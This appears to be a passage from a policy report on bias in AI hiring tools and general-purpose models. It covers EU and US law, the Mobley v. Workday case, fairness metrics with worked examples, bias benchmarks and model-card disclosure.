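The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider of a high-risk system. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, admission to schools and access to public benefits. The argument for putting it there is that bias often enters through the data, and later users cannot easily remove it. The LAION-400M study described earlier gives this view some support, since it linked the gender bias of two models to their training captions.

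Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A company that trained an applicant-ranking tool on American applications would have to consider whether the tool works for apprenticeship applicants in Bavaria.

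In the example, the software company is the provider because it built a recruitment system and sells it under its own name. The developer of the underlying language model is not the provider of that system. An employer can also become a provider by putting its own brand on a high-risk system, or by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants.

The software company can examine the old hiring decisions it used to fine-tune the model. It probably cannot examine the text used to train the base model, since many developers who publish weights do not publish their data. So it would have to test the finished tool and correct any bias it found. If the bias came from the base model, several companies might each have to correct the same fault.

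The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, providers may keep supplying designs that are already lawfully on the market, and need not meet the new requirements unless they change those designs significantly. A vendor that releases a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without complying with Article 10.

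The obvious objection to a duty on developers is that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The Act largely allows for this. It requires developers to document these models, including any methods they used to detect identifiable biases in the training data, but it exempts most developers who release their models under an open-source licence.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds little about discrimination. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those classed as a systemic risk under the Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that companies should consider when they look for other risks. A company could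 conclude that bias in its model is not a systemic risk and do no more about it under that chapter.

Leaving the strict duty with the company that builds the hiring system is defensible, because that company knows what the tool is for. This arrangement would work better if the model's original developer had to give the company test results, or at least enough information to know what to test.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

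To find out whether a tool disadvantages Black applicants, somebody has to know or estimate which applicants are Black. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so companies can test for bias against women or older people under the ordinary rules.

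The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use these special categories to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. One example in the recitals is tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting them. The permission already applies, so that companies can prepare for Article 10 before it takes effect.

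The use of such data must be exceptional and strictly necessary. All six of these conditions also apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and the company protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
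- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The first condition will rule out many uses of real data. Researchers often test hiring tools with invented applications that are identical except for names associated with different groups. If that is enough to find the bias, a company is not allowed to use its applicants' ethnicity. Invented applications are less useful for finding out whether a tool harms a group through real differences in people's careers, such as which schools they went to, so a company has a better case for using real records to test for that.

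The ban on sharing also causes a problem when an employer holds the ethnicity records but its software supplier has the expertise to test the model, because the employer cannot simply send the supplier the records. The supplier might instead send testing software for the employer to run, but a small employer would probably need help with that.

Article 4a does not require anyone to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias under Article 10 once it applies, and Article 4a lets them use the data they need. The article states that it creates no obligation for anyone else, so the developer of a general-purpose model may use sensitive data to check for bias, if it meets all six conditions, or may decide not to check.

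### The vendor that screens for many employers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, an American HR software company. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important test so far of whether a vendor must answer for decisions its customers make with its software. Most of the surviving claims depend on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify it. The applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

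In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and the laws on age and disability have similar wording. Lin found it plausible that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants, and that its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process". Part of her aim was to avoid a loophole in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity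 Commission (EEOC), which enforces these federal laws, had supported the agent theory.

An agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, but an employer can neither see Workday's decision rules nor supervise them as they run. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that under agency law the test is whether the employer has a right of control, even if it rarely uses that right. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Workday also relies on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII. Lin distinguished that case, and as Chang explains, the appeals court was worried about holding individuals with limited means liable, which is hardly a concern for a large software company.

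In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants over forty. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the shared question is whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on these applicants. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July the judge extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

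In January 2026 Workday began arguing that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, which two federal appeals courts have held, as HR Dive reports. A 2017 decision in the California district had held that it does. Workday said that this decision rested on deference to the EEOC's reading of the law, and that the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024. According to Chang, the court replied that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. It granted part of Workday's motion and denied the rest, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In March Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. These rulings decide which claims may go forward, and none of them finds that the software discriminates.

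The strongest reason to involve vendors is that they can see patterns their customers cannot. An employer with thirty applicants for a post learns almost nothing from having rejected all four who were over fifty. A vendor with records from thousands of employers can tell whether older people fare worse everywhere. Vendors object that their customers write the job requirements and make the final decision, so a difference between groups may have nothing to do with the software. That is often true and is a good reason to keep employers liable as well, but it does not excuse a vendor that never checked whether the same difference appears across many employers with different requirements.

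California has written part of this reasoning into its employment rules. Since October 2025, the rules have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional hiring function for the employer, including through an automated system. The rules do not require companies to test for bias, but courts may consider whether they did, so a vendor that has not tested will find it harder to defend itself.

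### Relying on existing discrimination law

Others argue that nobody needs a new duty. The law already forbids employers from rejecting a woman because of her sex, whether a manager or a machine makes the decision. They say separate AI rules repeat existing law, differ from state to state and burden companies that have harmed no one. Colorado's experience is some evidence for this view, since the state spent two years revising its AI law and repealed it before it applied to anyone.

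The US federal government has gone further. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on AI in hiring, which had explained how disparate impact applies to algorithms. An executive order in April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" to the maximum degree possible, and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also given up disparate-impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

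The government's worry about race-conscious decisions is partly justified. A company that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may quietly adjust its scores until the groups' results are equal, and federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. But a policy against disparate impact is different from a policy of relying on existing law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. An executive order can change what federal agencies do, but it cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Gerald Maatman, a lawyer quoted in CXM (2026), calls the theory "alive and well" in cases such as Mobley's.

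Private lawsuits, however, are a weak substitute for a public enforcer. Mobley has been in court since early 2023, and few rejected applicants could keep a case going that long. The larger problem is that a regulator that looks only for deliberate discrimination would miss accidental bias. A model trained on old hiring decisions can rank women lower without anyone at the software company or the employer knowing. Deliberate discrimination by algorithm surely happens too, but most of the bias researchers find in models is accidental.

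### A duty of political neutrality

The US government also uses the word "bias" in another sense. In a July 2025 order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump criticized models that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. Under the order, federal agencies must buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers.

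The procurement rules of December 2025 require agencies to write these principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give the model, or similar documents, without handing over the weights.

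This rule is easy to justify in principle for government purchases. A civil servant who asks for a summary of a tax dispute should not get the developer's politics with it, and citizens of any party could agree on that. Applying the rule is harder because someone has to decide what neutral means, and people disagree about which facts belong in a fair summary. An official who can end a contract over a slanted answer also has power over what models say. Disclosure is probably the safest part of the policy, because it lets buyers judge for themselves.

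In July 2026 the FTC proposed to extend a similar idea well beyond government contracts. An executive order of December 2025 had instructed it to explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposed statement would treat a company as deceptive if it steers its model towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names Colorado's law as one reason a company might do this, and warns that complying with a state law would not excuse it. A company may be able to avoid the charge by disclosing what its model is meant to do.

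EPIC (2026) objected to the proposal, arguing that the FTC has no power to override state laws and had not shown how obeying them deceives anyone. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* pointed out that Colorado's original law did not expressly require ideological bias, only measures against discrimination. Others objected on free-speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth", and the ACLU (2026) noted that the Constitution protects some uses of AI as speech or editorial activity.

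The strongest criticism challenges the idea that an uncorrected model is the accurate one. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) argued that models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is a "feature, not a bug". *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, also disputes that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate.

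The critics are clearly right about the hiring tool in the example. Its low scores for women reflect past managers' decisions, which are a poor guide to how well the women would have worked, so correcting the scores would probably make the tool more accurate. Image generators are a harder case. In many countries most engineers are men, and a model that draws men and women equally often does not match those proportions. However, a user who asked for a picture of an engineer did not ask for a statistic, and would hardly be misled by a picture of a woman. Accuracy does matter when the request is for something specific, such as a group portrait of the popes.

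### What a host of general-purpose models owes

None of the laws described here requires a platform to test the general-purpose models that other people upload for bias. Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies. Article 10 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model on a repository is not such a system until someone builds one with it. The documentation duties for general-purpose models apply to their developers. The American neutrality rules cover language models that federal agencies buy. They could apply to a platform that sells an agency access to one, but they would not require the platform to check whether the model discriminates in hiring.

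Colorado's law comes closer to covering platforms than most laws do. It excludes web hosting and data storage from its definition of automated decision-making technology, which should protect a site that only stores a ranking model. But its definition of a developer includes anyone who offers a covered tool or otherwise makes one commercially available, and that might describe a platform that sells access to a hiring model on its own servers. Such a platform would have to supply documents about the tool's uses, training data and known limitations, but it would not have to test the tool for limitations.

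The law also exempts the maker of a component if someone builds it into a decision-making tool without the maker's actual knowledge. This is fair to a developer whose language model ends up in a product it doesn't know about, but it also gives companies a reason not to ask what their customers are doing.

A platform takes on more responsibility when it does more than store models. If Hugging Face built a system for ranking applicants and sold it under its own name, it would be the provider, and Article 10 would apply to it in full from December 2027. If it distributed somebody else's finished ranking system as part of its business, it might have to check that the system carried the EU's conformity mark and the required documents, but not whether the results were fair. Under the theory in *Mobley*, an American platform that scored applicants for employers could be their agent. Chang would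 exclude a vendor that supplies only a database and does no scoring, and a model repository is much more like that vendor than like Workday. A platform that rents out servers on which an employer runs a model it chose itself falls between a repository and Workday, though the employer has probably not handed over any part of its hiring to the platform.

The Digital Services Act could require more of a platform if the Commission designated it as very large. Under Article 34, such a platform must assess its risks every year, including negative effects on fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination. A designated repository might test its most popular models as part of that assessment, or promote those with published test results, but Article 34 requires neither.

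A platform can voluntarily test models with invented applications or standard sets of questions. Using real data would be harder, because a host that is neither a provider nor a deployer cannot rely on Article 4a's permission to use people's ethnicity or health records. The platform could still ask uploaders for their own test results before listing any model they advertise for hiring or lending. For a general-purpose model, it would first have to decide what to test, since one person may download the model to write job advertisements and another to rank applicants.

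## How bias in a model is measured

Hugging Face can run a model that ranks job applicants on the day it is uploaded, before any employer has used it to reject anyone. Researchers disagree about whether a platform can know that early that the model is biased. Some treat bias as partly a property of the model, which a standard test can find before anyone uses it. Experiments by Sivakumar and colleagues support this view to a degree, because a base model's skewed associations between occupations and gender remained after it was adapted. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite view, describing most existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as "trick tests", contrived to provoke biased answers and only loosely connected to how people use models. If that is right, a platform would have to test each use separately, but it does not know those uses when the model is uploaded.

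### Selection rates and error rates

The simplest measures count decisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool selects, and its impact ratio compares that rate with the best-treated group's:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb. Under the rule, if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, that is evidence that the selection method disadvantages the group. The employer may still be able to justify the method.

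Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and a tool selects 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, which fails the rule. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by the amount by which it would typically vary if the tool treated both groups alike:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

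Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants, 34%. The result is about 4.0. By convention, statisticians call a value above 1.96 significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

At a small employer, 25 men and 25 women apply, and the tool selects 10 men and 7 women. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z is only about 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80, and the employer would have passed. Now suppose a vendor has 50,000 applicants of each sex, and its tool selects 40% of the men and 38% of the women. The ratio is 0.95, which passes easily, but z is about 6.5. The gap amounts to 1,000 women and is almost certainly not due to chance.

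Selection rates ignore whether the people selected could do the job. Error rates take this into account. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects. A tool has equal error rates if both are the same for every group. Calibration starts from the score instead. A tool is calibrated across groups if a given score means the same chance of being suitable whoever receives it:

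P(suitable | score s, group A) = P(suitable | score s, group B)

When the tool gives only a yes or no, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who are suitable.

Each of these measures sounds like a reasonable definition of fairness, but a tool usually cannot satisfy all of them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains why with one equation, in which p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is suitable:

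FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. The suitable people the tool selects make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Multiplying these two numbers gives the share of the group who are false positives, and dividing that by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. The table shows this for a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

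| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Suitable applicants rejected (FNR) | 100 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Unsuitable applicants selected (FPR) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Total selected | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable share of those selected (PPV) | 80% | 80% |

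An employer could trust the tool's selections equally for both groups, and suitable applicants would have the same chance of being selected in each. Yet an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B, and group B's impact ratio is 0.40, half the four-fifths rule's threshold. The employer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by selecting 120 more unsuitable people from it, but then only half of the people selected from group B would be suitable.

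The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In the data that *Fair prediction with disparate impact* examines, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A false positive in court can lead to jail, whereas one in hiring benefits the applicant.

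A gap in false-positive rates can still mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's rate falls when more low-risk people join the group, even if the tool treats nobody better. In the table, 1,500 more unsuitable applicants from group A, all rejected, would lower its rate from 20% to 5% and make the two groups' rates equal.

The base rates are also open to dispute, because nobody observes suitability directly. If an employer infers suitability from old performance ratings, and the managers who wrote them underrated women, a tool can look well calibrated by repeating the managers' mistake. *PopResume* (2026) tries to distinguish group differences due to job-relevant qualifications from those due to stand-ins for race or sex. Somebody still has to decide which qualifications are relevant to each job.

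A general-purpose language model on a repository has no applicants, so it has no selection rate or error rate. Researchers have developed other tests for such models, using questions, fictional people and generated pictures.

### Question benchmarks

The best-known set of questions for measuring bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, published in 2022. It has 58,492 questions about age, race, religion, disability and other characteristics. In one question of this type, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong: Maria, John or "not answerable". The last answer is correct because the story doesn't include enough information to tell. Other versions include enough to identify the right person.

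For the ambiguous stories, the usual bias score, as *MASCRDM* (2026) sets it out, is:

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of definite answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model correctly declines to answer 90 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 8 of the other 10. Its score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6, close to the ideal of zero. If it declined only half the time and its definite answers were just as stereotyped, it would score 30. A model can therefore score well by learning when to abstain. Researchers compute the score in different ways, according to *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), so two published scores may not be comparable.

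Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, studied what happens when a model cannot abstain. They adapted BBQ and several other benchmarks to ask 19 open-weight models each question in two forms. One form asks about a single person, for example whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. The other makes the model choose between Mary and James. Neither form gives information that would justify a preference.

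In most of the tests, most models looked nearly neutral when they judged people one at a time, but much less so when they had to choose between them. The gap was large for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta. In scenarios where somebody receives a benefit, it treated men and women the same when the researchers asked about them separately, but picked the woman almost nine times in ten when it had to choose. When the researchers added the option "prefer not to answer", it took that option 92% of the time, but its remaining answers still favoured women about two to one. It also gave stereotyped answers to 63% of the ambiguous BBQ questions about gender and attributed almost all toxic remarks to men.

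No single score could summarise those results, which also changed with the prompt. When the researchers stopped asking Llama to reason step by step, its preference for women in the benefit scenarios fell from 88% to 62%. Across all the models, the difference between the two forms disappeared when the story contained enough information to answer the question.

An employer can use these findings by having a model score each applicant alone instead of comparing two at a time. They are less useful to a platform labeling the model, because the platform does not know which method the employer will use.

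### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested employers for bias by sending out matching applications under different names. The same method works on models, and it comes much closer to measuring a decision than a benchmark question does. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models about 6,000 real American job postings, with four pairs of invented candidates per posting. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to an interview.

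Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, larger than the 1.6 points in a comparable field experiment with real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

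Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the bias in early models and then settled near neutrality. That is plausible, but their panel includes only one model from before 2024. The firmer conclusion is that a platform cannot assume which group a model disadvantages. A model biased in favour of Black applicants or women would also be unfair, since it would reject other people because of their names.

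The apparent direction of a model's bias can change with the question it is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and one from DeepSeek, to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1% to 2.8%. Yet in Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. An employer that relied on a model with both biases could interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

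But Keita and colleagues changed the wording of the résumés as well as the names, using words such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

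These differences are small, and models also vary from run to run. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, using 572 CVs for 11 jobs. They first ran each unchanged CV through the models seven times. In an average run, about 30% of the candidates with the five best average scores fell off the shortlist of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, even though their CVs had not changed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 18% did. The researchers then added a name, or a line stating gender, ethnicity or origin, to the CVs. This removed between 25% and 50% of Luna's shortlisted candidates and between 4% and 15% of Sol's, often no more than rerunning the unchanged CVs did. Neither model's scores differed significantly between groups.

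That result does not rule out a bias too small to detect through the noise. JEV, a model that returns probabilities without writing text, gave nearly the same scores every time, so the researchers could detect very small effects. The largest was 0.37 points out of 100, in favour of candidates who stated an African origin. A platform that compared the models by counting significant results would rank JEV as more biased than Luna, mainly because JEV's scores are more consistent.

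It is also easy to mistake noise for bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with names from six groups. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the gap between two identical runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and called the disparity substantial. But even when there is no bias, the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. After correcting for this, they found only a small effect in hiring, where white male names scored lowest.

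### Counting who appears in pictures

Bias in an image generator is easier to see, at least across many images. *Stable Bias* (2023), an early study led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, examined images of 150 occupations from Stable Diffusion and other generators. Men and white people dominated the images.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, extended this work to four generations of Stable Diffusion. They wrote five prompts for each of 20 occupations, none mentioning gender, and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each model, or 8,000 in all. A face-analysis program labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The share was about 77% in versions 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81% in SDXL, and fell to 70% in version 3 Medium.

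A researcher has to choose what to compare such a count with. Gupta and Brown used American employment statistics. By that standard, the models exaggerate real differences. Women make up 16% of engineers but 3–4% of the engineers in the pictures, and 48% of scientists but at most 18% of those in the pictures. Only 22% of the social workers in version 2.1's pictures were women, compared with 82% of American social workers. A designer who wants equal numbers would use 50% instead, and a user in Lagos might reject both standards.

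Even the employment figures depend on judgement. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a figure of 46% women, which averages janitors (about 29%) and housekeeping staff (about 89%). The program that labels faces can also be wrong, though it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures. All the pictures were 512 pixels square, which may have affected the results for SDXL because Stability AI designed that version for larger pictures.

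The share of men also depended on how the request was worded. Across the five phrasings, it had a standard deviation of 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 points in version 3 Medium, which was the least male-dominated version but the most sensitive to wording. A platform that tested version 3 Medium with only one phrasing could by accident get a result that made it look less biased, or more biased, than it is.

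Commercial generators have strong defaults as well. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Over 96% of the people in each model's pictures appeared white. Google's model produced mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, so a test of only their combined output could have missed the difference in gender.

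### Tests of political slant

Political bias is harder to measure because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Many researchers give models the Political Compass, a multiple-choice questionnaire that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines whether a model's position on these scales changes with the language, instructions or assigned role. It observes that models told to answer as centrists gave much the same answers as they did with no role.

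This does not prove that the models are neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that neither the middle of a questionnaire nor the average of public opinion is automatically neutral. Most people also ask chatbots open questions instead of giving them questionnaires. The paper proposes judging an answer by whether people on opposing sides of the issue approve of it. Refusing to discuss abortion fails this test, because a refusal may satisfy nobody even if it favours neither side.

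Another method compares how a model treats opposite requests. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a scheme from Anthropic in which a model receives one request in favour of a position and one against it. A second model then judges whether the two answers are equally good, how far each complies, and how much each hedges. If a chatbot writes a confident essay for a wealth tax but fills the essay against it with warnings, the difference in hedging counts as slant. The study finds that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the request. The judge's instructions are always in English, even when the answers are not, so some of that change might come from the judge.

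AI companies run tests like these on their own models but disclose too little about their methods, according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. A platform that wanted to publish a neutrality score, or an American agency that wanted to buy a neutral model, would first have to choose a definition of neutrality, and different definitions can give different results for the same model.

### Whether the scores predict treatment

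A benchmark is useful to a platform only if a model that does badly on it also treats people worse in practice. One way to check this is to see whether tests of the same thing give similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks were mostly similar, but rankings on bias benchmarks often were not. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions was closer to its rank on BBQ's race questions than to its rank on a different gender benchmark. A model's rank seems to depend more on the design of the test than on the kind of bias the test is supposed to measure.

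BBQ did particularly poorly. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. The gym question suggests why. A model may answer "John" because it associates men with strength, or because it fails to notice that the story doesn't say. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes of both kinds and appear less biased. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

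Knowledge can lower a model's score on other tests too. In DecodingTrust-Fair, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from a description that includes race and sex. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences between groups and so get a worse fairness score. Predicting larger differences would be a serious fault in a lending tool but might be useful in a tool for studying wages.

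Bias has several forms, and a model could have one without another, so benchmarks can disagree without any of them being bad. When they do disagree, a platform cannot use one benchmark's score to stand for the others. *Bias in Language Models* compared tests based on realistic tasks and found that even their results were largely uncorrelated from one use to another, which supports the view that each use needs its own test.

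Language can also change the result. *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 Sonnet chose the unbiased answer at least 98% of the time, while the open-weight Qwen3-30B chose it 48.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' English version of BBQ, a Qwen3 model of the same size chose the neutral answer 98.5% of the time when that option was available. The two tests differ in more than language, but a host that ran only the English one would have had little reason to worry about Japanese users.

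The same model may behave differently in different products. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which includes BBQ among its tests, warns against assuming that scores from a developer interface apply to the chatbot that ordinary people use. A result for a base model is a reasonable hint about models fine-tuned from it, because an inherited bias tends to keep its pattern. It is only a hint, because anyone can fine-tune a fairly ordinary model on hateful posts, as happened with GPT-4chan.

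Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. If a model favors men in many tests, across wordings and languages, an employer should expect bias when using it to hire, and a platform can fairly warn people about it. A good score on BBQ does not justify a "safe for hiring" badge.

A model can also treat groups equally and still be poor at the job, which a bias test alone would not reveal. Ul Haq and colleagues tested their models on CVs already labelled as suitable or unsuitable for a position. GPT-6 Luna scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected more than half of the suitable candidates at the threshold the researchers chose for it.

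### What model cards disclose

Developers could share their test results in the model card, but many do not. In a 2024 study of about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that uploaders had filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the section on training. A later analysis of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found information about bias for 18% of them and about the training data for 14%.

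*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a higher figure, with about 60% of 100 Hugging Face model cards including something on bias and fairness, though the discussion was often superficial. More than 90% of the same cards covered the model's architecture and performance. The 100 cards were hand-picked, so they probably include a larger share of well-known models than a sample of 159,000 does, and well-known developers tend to write fuller cards.

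*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable records for nearly 98,000 Hugging Face models. These records are meant to list a model's components and documentation in a standard form. About 39% listed datasets and 17% listed technical limitations. None had an entry for ethical considerations or intended use, which may be due as much to the software that compiled the records as to the model cards.

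A sentence such as "this model may reflect biases in its training data" counts as disclosure in surveys like these, but it is true of nearly every language model and gives an employer nothing to act on. A useful model card would give the test, the exact version of the model, the prompts and languages, the number of runs and the result for each group. Hugging Face could ask for these in separate fields, so people could search for models with recent results and see which tests an uploader had left out.

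### What a host can test and what a deployer must

A host could run many of these tests on popular models itself, with fairly little computing time or money. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to run 56 benchmarks on 53 models, or roughly 20 hours per model. Gupta and Brown generated their 8,000 pictures on one consumer graphics card. Ul Haq and colleagues paid $23 for all their calls to GPT-6 Luna. Hugging Face could test the few hundred models that people download most and the base models that many others are built on, though testing all 2.9 million of its models this thoroughly would be unreasonable.

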